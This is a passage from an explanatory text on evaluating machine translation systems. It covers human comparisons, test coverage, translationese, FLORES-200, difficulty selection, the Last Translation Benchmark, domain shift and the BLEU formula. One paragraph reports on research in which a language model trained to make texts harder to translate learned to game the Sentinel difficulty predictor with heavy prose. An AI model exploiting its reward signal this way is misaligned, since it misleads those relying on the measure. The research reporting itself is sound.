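A newer difficulty is that work attributed to humans may have been done by machines. Hassan and colleagues noticed in 2018 that crowd workers hired to translate often pasted the text into an online translator, and people can now quietly use AI tools for far more kinds of work. Testers have to prevent this if they want to know what people can do unaided. If they want to know whether a system would improve on current practice, they should let people use their usual tools, which for many translators include machine translation. Both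 comparisons are sensible, but they can give opposite answers about the same system, so a claim that mentions humans should make clear which one it rests on.

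## Choosing test material that covers the claim

Even a fair comparison with human translators supports a claim only about texts like the ones tested. Coverage is how much of the claimed range of inputs the test material represents. To check it, a tester lists the kinds of input the claim includes and marks the ones tested. The tester then either narrows the claim or explains why the results should apply to the rest.

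### Counting directions and documents

Languages are the easiest part of the range to list. A claim that a system translates between any two of *n* languages covers *n* × (*n* − 1) directions, because each language can be translated into all the others. For 200 languages, that is 200 × 199 = 39,800 directions. In 2025 WMT had people rate translations in 16 directions, about one for every 2,500 in such a claim. Of the 16 that Kocmi and colleagues list, 13 start from English, two from Czech and one from Japanese. None goes into English, so the 2025 ratings aren't direct evidence about Chinese-to-English translation, the subject of the 2018 parity claim.

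Two hundred languages make 39,800 translation directions, and nobody could afford to have people rate them all, so a claim about 200 languages always depends on inferring from tested directions to untested ones. That's reasonable when the languages are similar and have similar amounts of training text. It's much less reasonable to infer from English-to-Czech results how well a system translates English to Maasai, where the best system scored under 10 out of 100. If testers choose the directions for which translators are easy to hire, the average will probably overstate how well the system does in the untested ones.

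Tencent's Hunyuan team covered far more directions, using LLM judges, in *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on translation models for 102 languages. A claim about all of these would cover 10,302 directions. The team tested:

- all 1,056 directions among 33 languages
- 256 directions between 64 lower-resource languages (ones with less digital text) and Chinese or English
- ten directions between Mandarin and Tibetan, Uyghur, Mongolian, Kazakh and Cantonese

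The team tested 1,322 of the 10,302 possible directions between 102 languages, or 13 percent. The gaps aren't random, because they include all 4,032 directions between two of the 64 lower-resource languages, which are probably among the hardest. The team also used WMT's 2026 test but left out English to Ligurian, Ladin and Northern Sámi, so its average for that test covers 20 of WMT's 23 announced directions. The results support a claim about 33 languages in any combination and 64 more when paired with Chinese or English, but not about "any of 102 languages into any other".

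Kinds of text are harder to list than languages, because a label like "literary" can stand for very little material. Here is some of what Kocmi and colleagues collected for WMT25:

| Label | What the test contained | What else the label might suggest |
|---|---|---|
| News | In English, 14 opinion pieces from February 2025 | Ordinary reports of events |
| Literary | In English, two chapters of one amateur story; in Japanese, chapters from two stories of 1938 and 1942 | Published novels, poetry, plays |
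| Social | In English, nine threads from the social network Mastodon; in Czech, personal messages from users of a translation service | Posts from larger platforms |
| Speech | Clips of 30 to 50 seconds from YouTube videos | Phone calls, meetings, whole lectures |

The English literary material has 9,921 words, more than any other English domain in the test. The organisers divided it into 85 segments, but these share an author, a plot and characters. Ratings of all 85 are therefore much weaker evidence about fiction in general than ratings of 85 passages from different books would be. Counting the independent documents as well as the words gives a better idea of how much a test covers.

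### Translated text as test material

Even a text in the right language and domain can be unrepresentative if it is itself a translation. Translated text is often simpler, more explicit and less ambiguous than text originally written in the language, and it may keep traces of the source language. Such features are called *translationese*.

Many source sentences in early WMT test sets were themselves translations, because the organisers saved money by using each set in both directions. For Chinese and English in 2017, they collected about 1,000 sentences in each language and had people translate them into the other. Half of the "Chinese" sentences in the Chinese-to-English test were therefore translations from English, and systems had to translate them back. Few users need this, and it's probably easier than translating original Chinese, because a human translator has already smoothed out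 some of the difficulties. In samples of equal length, Toral and colleagues found that the ratio of different words to total words was 13 percent higher in the original Chinese than in the translated Chinese, which is a sign of such smoothing.

They also had raters rank translations from both halves of the set. Graham, Haddow and Koehn (2019), in *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation*, divided the Microsoft team's own ratings in the same way:

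| Ratings | Translation | Original Chinese | Chinese translated from English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toral and colleagues (TrueSkill score) | Agency's human translation | 1.939 | 0.772 |
| | Combo-6 | 1.199 | 1.059 |
| Microsoft (average out of 100) | Agency's human translation | 67.1 | 70.0 |
| | Combo-6 | 64.3 | 73.8 |

In both sets of ratings, the human translation scores higher on text originally written in Chinese, and Combo-6 scores higher on text that had been translated into Chinese. In Toral's data, only the human lead is statistically significant. The near-tie that Microsoft reported was thus an average of these two opposite results, and it depended on WMT having mixed the two kinds of text half and half.

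The samples are small. Toral's translated half came from only eight articles. The Microsoft averages come from more than 800 ratings per translation in each half, but Graham and colleagues point out that those ratings covered just 92 original sentences and 89 translated ones.

Easier English-language stories can't explain the results in both translation directions. If those stories were easier, English-to-Chinese systems should have done better on the half of the test that was originally English. Graham and colleagues compared the two halves for every system at WMT in 2017 and 2018, and all 25 English-to-Chinese systems scored higher on the half that was originally Chinese, by an average of 8.4 points out of 100. The Chinese-to-English systems scored higher on the half that was originally English, by 3.6 points on average.

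The same pattern appeared for all 16 language pairs they examined. The average gap was smallest for Russian to English, at 1.65 points, and largest for English to Latvian, at 18.04. But human rankings of the systems were very similar on both halves for most pairs, although the correlation fell to 0.703 for Turkish to English in one year. (Rankings based on BLEU were far less stable, with a correlation as low as 0.106.) So translated test material weakens claims about how good a system is, including parity claims, more than it weakens claims that one system is better than another.

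Graham and colleagues recommended excluding source texts that were themselves translations from test sets, and WMT has used only original source texts since 2019. Organisers therefore have to collect new texts for every source language, and in 2025 they covered only three languages.

### FLORES-200

Collecting original texts in every language is usually too expensive for tests that cover many languages. FLORES-200, which Meta researchers released in 2022, consists of English sentences and human translations of them into about 200 languages. Because every language has the same sentences, developers can use them to score any of the 39,800 translation directions, but only the 199 that start from English have original source text. The *Hy-MT3* tests include 1,312 FLORES directions. Of these, 96 start from English, and the other 93 percent use translations as source text.

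In *Languages Still Left Behind*, Taguchi and colleagues (2025) examined data from the later version, FLORES+, in Asante Twi, Japanese, Jinghpaw and South Azerbaijani. Many of the translations fell short of the 90 percent quality standard that FLORES's makers claimed, and annotators found the source sentences too specialised and too focused on the English-speaking world. Just copying names from the source could earn a BLEU score well above zero. Models the team trained on good natural text did poorly on FLORES+ but much better on a test closer to how people use the languages.

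These four languages show that FLORES scores can be too high or too low, though four are too few to show how common these faults are among all 200. One model can score higher by copying names, and another can score lower because its training prepared it for the topics Jinghpaw speakers actually write about. A high average over FLORES supports a claim about translating these English sentences and their translations, but a claim about everyday use in 200 languages needs other evidence.

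### Saturation and the search for harder texts

A test is saturated when the best systems all score so close to the top that it no longer separates them. In the *Hy-MT3* tests, seven leading models scored between 94.6 and 96.8 out of 100 on FLORES directions that pair English with languages other than Chinese. Gemma4-31B, a much smaller model, scored 94.9. But when the same eight models translated between Mandarin and the five languages listed earlier, their scores ranged from 71.4 to 92.2. Saturation therefore suggests that a test has become too easy for these systems, but it doesn't show that translation is solved.

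WMT responded in 2025 by selecting difficult texts, using a method from Proietti, Perrella and colleagues (2025). *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* defines a text's difficulty for a given system and target language as the quality score of the resulting translation, so a low score means a difficult text. The paper's best predictor, Sentinel, is a neural model that estimates from the source text alone how well systems will translate it. The WMT organisers ran Sentinel on every paragraph of their candidate documents, averaged the estimates for each document and kept the most difficult documents. They then read these and discarded any that were garbled. For speech, they discarded 90 percent of the clips in the difficulty selection and about two thirds of the rest in the manual check.

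The WMT25 organisers selected texts for difficulty only in news, speech and social media posts, because they didn't have enough material in the other domains to be selective. An average over all of WMT25 therefore combines texts chosen for difficulty with texts that weren't.

Proietti and colleagues tested such predictors on pairs of texts that the same system had translated into the same language, checking how often the predictor and the human ratings agreed about which text was harder. Their measure is the share of agreements minus the share of disagreements, adjusted for ties and averaged over systems and languages, so 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On WMT's 2024 data, Sentinel scored 0.182, text length alone scored 0.121, and GPT-4o, when asked to judge difficulty, scored at most 0.080. Ignoring ties, 0.182 means that Sentinel picked the harder text about 59 times in 100, compared with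 50 for guessing.

No predictor that uses only the source text could have scored above 0.224 on this data, because it has to give each text one estimate for all systems and languages, and the systems often struggled with different texts. Proietti and colleagues found correlations of about 0.15 to 0.22 between the ratings of two machine systems on the same texts, and of 0.11 to 0.14 between those of a human translator and a machine, though noise in the ratings lowers all of these figures. The difficulty of a text therefore depends partly on which system or person translates it. WMT25's texts were probably harder than a random selection for most systems, but Sentinel's estimates don't show how much harder.

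Relying too heavily on a difficulty predictor can also backfire. In *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to rewrite WMT25 texts to make them harder to translate. They rewarded one version for rewrites that Sentinel rated as difficult. It learned to produce them, but when two systems translated the rewrites into Italian, the COMET quality score rose slightly, from 0.63 to 0.66. The rewrites did have a heavier style, with a readability index that rises with the number of long words per sentence going from 3.5 to 21.6. The model had apparently learned to write heavy prose because Sentinel overrates its difficulty. WMT's organisers made much milder use of Sentinel, choosing among texts that people had written for other reasons. But keeping only the top few percent of a predictor's list will still select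 some texts that are difficult and some that the predictor merely overrates.

When Zogaj and colleagues instead rewarded the model for lowering the COMET scores of actual translations, average quality fell to 0.48. Human raters confirmed that these rewrites led to worse translations, this time into German, and found the rewrites somewhat less natural than the originals. When training ran too long, the model fell back on a few phrases that reliably hurt translation, and one late version produced "high high" 1,965 times.

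### The Last Translation Benchmark

People can also look for failures directly, without a predictor. The Last Translation Benchmark (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach, using examples contributed by people who know the languages. The first version has 3,456 examples in 109 languages, all accepted by the organisers before 1 September 2026. About 95 percent are texts, averaging 20 words, and the rest include images, audio or video. Nearly three quarters involve translation into English, which WMT25 didn't test.

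Each example goes through these steps:

1. A contributor chooses a language pair, enters something to translate and writes a correct translation.
2. The benchmark's website shows how up to ten models translate it.
3. The contributor writes one or more verification rules, which state what a correct translation has to do or avoid.
4. An LLM checks every translation against every rule. All but two of the ten machine translations must break at least one rule, and the contributor's own translation must pass.
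5. A second contributor who is fluent in both languages checks that the failures are serious and that an expert human could have avoided them.

For example, one contributor entered "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record" for translation into Czech. The usual Czech word for a nurse, *sestra*, is feminine, but these nurses are men because they hold a men's record. The rule forbids *sestra* and similar words. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all broke it.

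The rules are there because a model that misses the nurses' sex when translating the sentence may well miss it again when grading a translation. Once a rule describes the problem, it is easy to check for and to avoid. When Zouhar and colleagues showed the rules to LLMs before they translated, the average share of examples passing all rules rose from 7.3 to 89.8 percent. When the LLMs had to write their own rules first, the share reached only 13 percent. The models could usually produce an acceptable translation, but they didn't identify what made the text difficult.

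The published scores cover 911 text-only examples that the organisers chose for difficulty, variety of output and balance between languages. Six LLMs each scored the translations in two ways, first by checking the rules and then as ordinary LLM judges without them. People also rated some of the translations, on a sample of 317 examples:

| Translation | Examples passing all rules | Score from LLM judges | Score from people without the rules | Score from people with the rules |
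|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor's own | 90 to 100% | 62 to 91 | 81.4 | 90.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37 to 44% | 72 to 95 | 77.0 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28 to 36% | 76 to 90 | Not rated | Not rated |
| Google Translate | 1 to 4% | 48 to 67 | 39.4 | 27.7 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 29 models, passing about 42 percent. All six LLM judges scored its translations higher than the human translations. People also rated seven of the sets of translations. When the six LLMs checked the rules, they all ranked these seven sets in the same order, which matched the human raters' order except that two neighbouring models were swapped. This is good evidence that rule-checking can rank systems on this material.

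It is weaker evidence about how bad the failures are. The contributor wrote both the rules and the human translation, so the translation was very likely to follow the rules. Before seeing them, raters scored it only about four points above Gemini's, and the gap grew to 23 points once they had read the rules. Reading the rules may have helped them notice serious errors they had missed, or it may have led them to care about details they would otherwise have ignored. Zouhar and colleagues acknowledge that raters and contributors may disagree about what matters.

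The benchmark's rules also limit how high the scores can be. At most two of the ten displayed models may pass an example, so those ten can't average more than 20 percent when an example enters the collection. On the 911 examples, they averaged about 13 percent with one of the LLMs as checker. The differences between models are more informative than the low average, but they favor the 19 models that contributors never saw, because nobody selected examples to defeat them.

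The 42 percent figure also reflects a particular point in time. *Hy-MT3* already includes newer models, such as GPT-6.1-Sol and Gemini-4-Argon, which are not among the 29. The organisers plan to keep adding examples and updating the displayed models, so a score on a later version won't be comparable with a score on the first. They suggest that developers report any score with the version, the languages and the LLM that checked the rules.

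### What each kind of sample can support

Zouhar and colleagues call their benchmark a "stress test" and say that it isn't meant to estimate the quality a typical user gets. For that, a tester needs a *representative* sample, in which each kind of input appears about as often as it does in use. The three kinds of sample support different claims:

| How testers get the texts | Example | Claim it can support |
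|---|---|---|
| Draw them at random from real use | A random selection of a translation service's requests | The system usually succeeds for these users, at roughly this rate |
| Keep the ones that seem hardest | News, speech and social posts at WMT25 | One system does better than another on demanding texts |
| Write or collect them because systems fail on them | The Last Translation Benchmark | The system doesn't always succeed, and these are some of its weaknesses |

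Only a random sample supports a statement about how often a system fails. If 300 randomly chosen documents contain no serious error, a tester can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than one document in 100 from the same source would have one. That calculation doesn't apply if the tester picked the documents some other way.

A test can use real material and still not be representative. The *Hy-MT3* team's real-world test has 5,000 samples spread evenly over ten domains, but people probably don't use a translator equally in all ten. Suppose a system gets 95 percent of chat messages right and 60 percent of contracts. Its average is 77.5 percent if the two count equally, 91.5 percent for someone who translates nine messages for every contract, and may be close to 60 percent for a law firm. If developers publish the separate results, users can work out the average for their own mix of material.

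Real material can also reveal problems that a tidy test misses. The team's previous model, Hy-MT2-30B-A3B, averaged between 88 and 92 on FLORES in the 33 main languages. When the team checked the model's translations of 5,000 real-world samples, it found at least one accuracy problem in 56 percent of them. The results don't contradict each other, because one is an average score and the other is the share of translations with any accuracy error. But a customer who saw only the FLORES scores would probably have expected far fewer errors.

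Typical translation quality can't be calculated from results on texts selected for difficulty. WMT25's organisers discarded most of their speech clips, and nobody rated translations of the discarded ones, so reweighting the results can't correct for their absence. The averages probably understate how well the systems handle ordinary clips, by an unknown amount. Similarly, a system that passes 42 percent of a collection of known failures may still translate nearly all everyday sentences correctly.

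Many AI benchmarks fit none of the three rows in the table, because their makers took whatever material was easy to get. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), a review of 445 language model benchmarks by 29 experts, found that 27 percent relied on such convenience samples. One of its examples is a benchmark that reuses questions from a mathematics exam taken without calculators. The examiners will have chosen numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score is poor evidence of how it handles larger numbers.

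## Checking whether the result holds in other domains

Suppose a developer tests a translation system on a random sample of last year's requests and claims only that it works for the people who sent them. The sample covers that claim very well. But if a hospital then starts using the system for discharge letters, the test is little guide to how well it will translate them. This is domain shift, a difference between the material people built or tested a system on and the material they use it for. Poor coverage is a fault in the test, because the claim includes inputs that nobody sampled, whereas domain shift can happen even after a perfect test, because people find new uses for a system. The developer can narrow the claim but can't make everyone use the system only for what it covers, so it helps to know how much quality changes when the material does.

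### Systems trained on a single domain

Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, measured this when neural translation was new. They took five collections of German texts with English translations: laws, medical documents, software texts, the Koran and film subtitles. They trained one neural system on each collection and another on all five, then tested every system on held-back sentences from every collection. These are the BLEU scores:

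| Trained on | Law | Medical | Software | Koran | Subtitles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 30.5 | 45.1 | 35.3 | 17.9 | 26.4 |
| Law | 31.1 | 12.1 | 3.5 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Medical | 3.9 | 39.4 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Software | 1.9 | 6.5 | 42.1 | 1.8 | 3.9 |
| Koran | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Subtitles | 7.0 | 9.3 | 9.2 | 9.0 | 25.9 |

Each column compares systems on the same sentences. On law, the medical system scored 3.9, the law system 31.1, and the system trained on everything 30.5. So the legal texts were not too hard for the technology, and the medical system's 39.4 on medical text did not indicate how badly it would do on legal text. Koehn and Knowles chose domains that are very far apart, so the table shows an extreme form of the problem.

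These systems also failed in a worrying way. The neural system trained on the Koran translated "Schaue um dich herum" ("Look around you") as "Take heed of your own souls", which is good English but completely wrong. An older kind of system, which pieced translations together from phrases, produced "Schaue by dich around" after training on medical text. A reader who knows no German can see that the second translation has failed but would have no reason to doubt the first.

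Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019), in *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, counted such failures using a newer neural design. Their German-to-English system, trained only on medical text, scored 61.5 BLEU on medical text and an average of 11.7 on the other four domains. The main author then rated 100 sentences per domain without knowing which system had translated them. Outside medicine, 35 percent of the neural translations were inadequate but at least partly fluent, a combination the paper calls hallucination. For example, the system translated a subtitle meaning "But be subtle about it" as a sentence about pharmacokinetics in patients with renal impairment.

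On medical text, the neural system's hallucination rate was only 2 percent, the same as the rater gave the human translations, so it may be noise. Outside medicine, the older phrase-based method had a hallucination rate of 4 percent and matched the neural system's average BLEU score, although it scored three points lower on medical text. A tester who compared the two only on medical text would have picked the neural system without learning about its risk of hallucination in other domains. A follow-up, *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation* (2020), used the same definition and found hallucination rates of 33 to 35 percent outside the training domain and 1 to 2 percent inside it.

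Domain shift accounts for only part of the drop from 61.5 to 11.7. When Müller and colleagues trained a system on all five domains, it averaged 35.4 on the four non-medical ones. Their conclusion that these texts are not inherently harder than the medical ones is plausible for law, where the score rose to 62.3, but the same system scored only 15.9 on the Koran and 18.5 on subtitles. By this rough comparison, training on all five domains recovers a little under half of the lost points. The rest may be lost because the texts are harder, or because they have so many acceptable translations that a system is unlikely to match the reference.

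### What changed with large language models

*Salute the Classic* (2024) repeated the experiment with Llama 2, Meta's 2023 language model, fine-tuning it on one domain at a time. Scores rose both inside and outside the training domain. The version fine-tuned on law scored 62.0 BLEU on law, about three points above a conventional translation system. But the gap between domains remained, and fine-tuning on the Koran instead of law lowered the law score by as much as 40 points.

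Some of the errors were also harder to spot. After fine-tuning on medical text, a model translated *Tatort* (German for "crime scene") in a subtitle as "the scene of the accident". The sentence reads well and is on the right subject, but "accident" should be "crime".

A larger Llama 2 model, fine-tuned on all the domains together, beat its single-domain versions in every domain except the Koran, where it was 0.3 points behind. General-purpose models now learn from an enormous variety of text, so they resemble the system in the top row of the 2017 table more than those in the rows below it. In widely used languages, a collapse like the medical system's is much less likely. However, developers of commercial models rarely disclose their training data, so an outside tester can't be sure that any given domain is new to the model. The practical alternative is to test several domains and see how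 much the results differ.

### WMT25 scores by domain

Kocmi and colleagues published their human ratings for each domain, along with a summary that is supposed to give the top system's scores for each language pair. For English to Estonian, the summary lists 96.8 out of 100 for literary text, 83.0 for news, 88.9 for social media and 71.0 for speech, with an average of 84.9. No system achieved this. The detailed results show that the summary combines the best score in each domain, whoever got it, and two of the four belong to the human translation:

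| English to Estonian | Literary | News | Social | Speech | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation | 96.8 | 83.0 | 82.3 | 68.2 | 83.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.3 | 78.1 | 88.9 | 71.0 | 78.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.0 | 71.4 | 72.2 | 64.9 | 72.2 |
| ONLINE-B (an anonymised online service) | 80.3 | 52.6 | 58.8 | 49.7 | 60.2 |
| Best score in each domain | 96.8 | 83.0 | 88.9 | 71.0 | 84.9 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall, at 78.8. It scored about four points below the human translation overall, but it trailed by 24.5 points on literary text and led by 6.6 on social media. The best system on literary text was ONLINE-B, which did far worse than Gemini on everything else. A publisher and a social media company could reasonably choose different systems based on the same test, but the publisher should be cautious because the literary scores all come from one story.

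Kocmi and colleagues report that literary text was the easiest domain and speech the hardest. The finding about literary text depends on looking only at the best scores. For Gemini in Estonian, literary text was almost as hard as speech. Across all the entrants that people scored from 0 to 100, the median was 77.0 for social media, 76.3 for news, 74.8 for literary text and 71.3 for speech. (The literary figure leaves out translations from Czech, which scored well in other domains, so it may be a little low by comparison.)

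The organisers are cautious about the high literary scores, because they didn't select these texts for difficulty and raters who mark errors may overlook dull writing.

Speech came last by either measure. WMT gave entrants the original videos and transcripts from a speech recognition program, and the organisers suspect that errors in the transcripts lowered the scores. The human translation into Estonian also dropped to 68.2 on speech, which suggests that much of the difficulty lay in the material rather than in any one system. The scores are therefore relevant to anyone planning to translate automatic transcripts of videos, but they probably understate how well the same systems would do on transcripts that a person had corrected.

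Egyptian Arabic is the starkest example. Gemini beat every other entrant, including the human translation, on literary text (88.4), social media (84.3) and speech (80.8), but scored 0.9 on news. Its overall score of 60.6 put it fourth and is far from its score in any single domain. GPT-4.1 scored between 74.7 and 80.4 in all four domains.

The likely reason is that Gemini translated the news into Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety that newspapers normally use. Kocmi and colleagues note that many systems did this when asked for Egyptian Arabic. The score of 0.9 may therefore mean that the translation was in the wrong variety, not that it was incomprehensible, and some readers would be happy with it. But a tester who had tried only stories, social media posts and speech would not have known this could happen.

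### Test suites and specialist texts

Even a domain average can hide a consistent weakness. WMT (2026) warns in its call for test suites that serious flaws can become "hidden in the average". A test suite is a set of texts that focuses on one problem or kind of material and has its own scoring method. Outside researchers write the suites, and WMT has every participating system translate them along with the main test.

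WMT25 had six test suites, three of which covered English to Icelandic. One tested the terminology of the EEA Agreement, which applies much of European Union law to Iceland, another tested sports vocabulary, and the third used Reddit posts full of misspellings and slang. ONLINE-G, an anonymised service, scored so low on automatic metrics that WMT did not have people rate its Icelandic translations. It came first on legal terminology, ninth on sports and 31st on the Reddit posts. GPT-4.1 shared second place among the machines in the main test but came tenth on legal terminology. These ranks are only roughly comparable because the suites score translations in different ways, but an Icelandic ministry choosing a system from the main results would not have considered ONLINE-G.

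In another suite, systems translated 1,000 Amazon product reviews from English into Russian and Serbian, where a sentence such as "I bought this" can reveal the writer's sex. The suite's gender score runs from -100, if all the translated reviews sound as if women wrote them, to 100, if they all sound as if men did. Most systems favoured the masculine. Seven systems in each language scored close to zero, between -10 and 10, because their biases went in different directions for different kinds of product and cancelled out in the total.

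Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *HardMTBench*, tested a wider range of specialist material. They had 22 systems translate 10,000 Chinese and English texts from 12 domains in both directions. To find demanding texts, they had an LLM rate nearly 80,000 candidates for specialist knowledge, difficulty and terminology, and kept the highest-rated in each domain. An LLM judge scored the translations. Average scores across all systems were highest for finance (92.0) and law (91.9) and lowest for film and television (82.8) and history (75.7).

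Many people would have guessed the opposite order, so the name of a domain is a poor guide to how well a system will do in it. The order partly reflects which texts were selected, since the history texts had the highest difficulty ratings of any domain. But difficulty can't explain all of it, because the film and television texts had lower difficulty ratings than the finance texts and still scored nine points worse.

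The high score for finance also needs qualifying. Li and colleagues checked whether each translation contained the expected equivalents of the source's technical terms, and in finance only 58 percent of the terms matched. Some of the other terms will have been translated with good alternatives, but a bank would want to know how many before relying on the score of 92.

Some systems' scores fell much more than others' on specialist texts. In Chinese-to-English translation, GPT-5.5 scored 94.9 on FLORES and Microsoft Translator scored 89.4. On *HardMTBench* they scored 91.4 and 77.8, so the gap grew from 5.5 points to 13.6. A buyer who saw only the FLORES scores might well have chosen the cheaper system.

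### Domain shift in the scorer

A score may change in a new domain because of the scorer rather than the translations. Li and colleagues also scored their systems with xCOMET, a learned metric. For Chinese-to-English translation, its average fell from 96.2 on FLORES to 63.5 on *HardMTBench*, while the LLM judge's fell only from 92.7 to 86.8. They attribute xCOMET's drop to how it behaves on unfamiliar text, and advise against comparing its scores on the two tests. Someone using only xCOMET could easily have concluded that the systems were failing badly.

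The Reddit suite had a similar problem. Its creators found that their automatic metric sometimes gave systems higher scores for copying a word such as "mooooorreeee" into the translation instead of translating it. Some of the surprising ranks on that suite may therefore come from the metric.

In 2022 the organisers of WMT's metrics task called learned metrics "robust to different domains". The test was too narrow for such a broad claim, because developers train these metrics mostly on human ratings from earlier WMTs, and WMT often reuses domains such as news. In *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains*, Zouhar, Ding and colleagues (2024) tested them on biomedical abstracts instead. Linguists with medical experience supplied about 25,000 ratings of translations in 11 language pairs.

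Comparing a metric's accuracy on news with its accuracy on medicine would have been misleading, because translations are easier to rank when they differ a lot in quality. Zouhar and colleagues instead used BLEU and two other simple metrics as a baseline, since these have no training that could favour one domain. They measured how much more closely each metric agreed with human raters than the baseline did. The advantage of metrics trained on WMT's human ratings, such as COMET, was much smaller on biomedical text than on WMT's texts, and in some cases it disappeared or reversed. Metrics like BERTScore, which uses the same underlying language model as COMET but no human ratings, kept their advantage. This suggests that training on WMT ratings caused the drop.

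The team also retrained COMET with 6,000 biomedical ratings added. Its agreement with human raters on biomedical text rose from 0.287 to 0.328, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ignoring ties, it picked the better of two translations about 66% of the time, up from 64%. The team calls the improvement dramatic, which seems generous, but it does show that COMET can learn to judge this material. Even without the extra ratings, COMET was the best of the metrics on biomedical text.

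The result covers only one unfamiliar domain, and the method assumes that the simple metrics work equally well everywhere. Giving up on learned metrics because of this result would be a mistake. It makes more sense to have people rate some translations in any new domain before trusting a metric there. The same applies to LLM judges, since testers usually can't find out what the judges were trained on.

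### From test questions to real users

The way people use a model can differ from the way it was tested in more than subject matter. In a randomised study of medical advice, Bean and colleagues found that language models working alone were good at naming the conditions in written medical cases, but members of the public who used the models to work through the cases were not. A claim that a model "can identify medical conditions" may therefore hold when the model is given a complete written case but not when a patient is chatting with it.

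A medical test question normally states the relevant symptoms clearly and ends when the model answers, but a patient has to decide what to mention, may leave out the most important symptom, and then has to understand the reply and decide whether to believe it. More medical questions in the same format would not reveal these problems, even if they covered every known disease. To claim that a model helps patients, a developer has to test it with people like those patients and compare them with people who use whatever they would otherwise have used, such as a search engine.

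### A procedure for checking other domains

These steps apply to translation systems and to most other AI systems:

1. **Name the intended use.** Say what the material is, who writes it and who will rely on the output. "Medical translation" is too vague, because discharge letters, research abstracts and patients' messages can give very different results.
2. **Hold out at least one domain during development.** Nobody should use it to train the system, adjust prompts or choose between versions. New documents alone are not enough. *North Small Translate* (2026), a report on a translation model from Cohere, tests the model on WMT's 2026 texts because they came out after the team had finished building it. This rules out training on those texts, but the developers may still have prepared for the same kinds of text, since WMT often reuses domains. One held-out domain is also a bare minimum. The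 medical system that Müller and colleagues trained scored 25.3 on law and 1.1 on the Koran, so a tester who had held out only law would have badly underestimated the damage.
3. **Check the scorer in the new domain.** Have qualified people rate a sample of the output, and see whether the automatic scores put the systems in the same order.
4. **Report every domain, including the worst.** Give the number of independent documents for each, because a small sample can produce a very low score by chance. The more domains a tester tries, the more likely it is that one of them will look bad for this reason, so it's worth testing the worst one again on fresh material.
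5. **Narrow the claim to match.** If the system does badly in one domain, the claim should exclude that domain or give its score separately.

An evaluator following these steps might report that Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 78.8 out of 100 when translating English into Estonian at WMT25, with scores from 71.0 on automatically transcribed speech to 88.9 on social media threads. The evaluator should add that the literary score comes from a single story. Hospital staff who read this would know to have a translator check the model's translations of a few dozen of their own discharge letters before deciding whether to use it.

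## Checking the automatic metric against human judgement

Checking automatic scores against human ratings of a sample of output is a small-scale form of *meta-evaluation*, the testing of an evaluation method. Researchers have tested translation metrics this way for more than twenty years, BLEU for the longest, and have repeatedly found that a metric agreed closely with people in one comparison and poorly in another.

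### How BLEU is calculated

BLEU works with n-grams, which are runs of *n* words in a row. For each *n* from 1 to 4, it takes the share of the translation's n-grams that also occur in the reference translation. This share is the precision, *p*ₙ. A repeated n-gram counts only as often as it occurs in the reference, so a system can't score well by writing "the" ten times. The formula takes the geometric mean of the four precisions and multiplies it by a brevity penalty, BP:

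BLEU = BP × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if *c* > *r*, and e^(1 − *r*/*c*) if *c* ≤ *r*

Here *c* is the number of words in the translation and *r* is the number in the reference. Without the penalty, a system could get a perfect score by translating only the few words it was likely to get right. *Natural Language Understanding with Distributed Representation* (2015) gives an example of such a translation, in which all four precisions are 1 and the penalty lowers the score to 0.064.

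Suppose the reference for a line in a medicine leaflet is "Patients must not take this medicine with alcohol", which has eight words. One system produces "Never take this medicine with alcohol", which is correct. Another leaves out a word and produces "Patients must take this medicine with alcohol", which is dangerous. Ignoring capital letters and punctuation, the calculation goes like this:

| | Never take this medicine with alcohol | Patients must take this medicine with alcohol |
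|---|---|---|
| Single words that match | 5 of 6 | 7 of 7 |
| Two-word runs | 4 of 5 | 5 of 6 |
| Three-word runs | 3 of 4 | 3 of 5 |
| Four-word runs | 2 of 3 | 2 of 4 |
| Product of the four | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Fourth root | 0.760 | 0.707 |
| Brevity penalty | e^(1 − 8/6) = 0.717 | e^(1 − 8/7) = 0.867 |
| BLEU | 0.54 | 0.61 |

The correct translation matches the reference slightly better overall, but it is two words shorter than the reference, while the dangerous translation is only one word shorter. After the length penalty, the correct translation scores lower. The formula gives "not" no more weight than any other word.

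BLEU's inventors meant it for whole test sets, so using it on a single sentence is a little unfair. The program adds up the matches over all the sentences before dividing, so accidents like this one may cancel out. *Meta-Evaluation of Translation Evaluation Methods* (2016) notes that on small amounts of text the four-word precision is often very low or even zero. A single zero precision makes the whole score zero.

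### What BLEU was validated for

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) introduced the metric in *BLEU: a Method for Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation*. They tested it on Chinese news that three commercial systems and two people had translated into English. Ten native speakers of English and ten bilingual speakers of Chinese rated 250 of the translations from 1 to 5. BLEU's correlation with the average ratings was 0.99 for the native English speakers and 0.96 for the bilingual speakers.

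These figures are excellent, but they come from five data points. The two human translations scored far above all three machines in both the ratings and BLEU, and any metric that detected this gap would have had a high correlation. BLEU also put the two closest machines in the right order, which is the kind of decision developers need help with, but a random guess would have had a 50% chance of doing the same. Papineni and colleagues offered BLEU as an "understudy" to human judges, for when developers need quick or frequent results, but researchers soon used it as their main evidence that one system was better than another.

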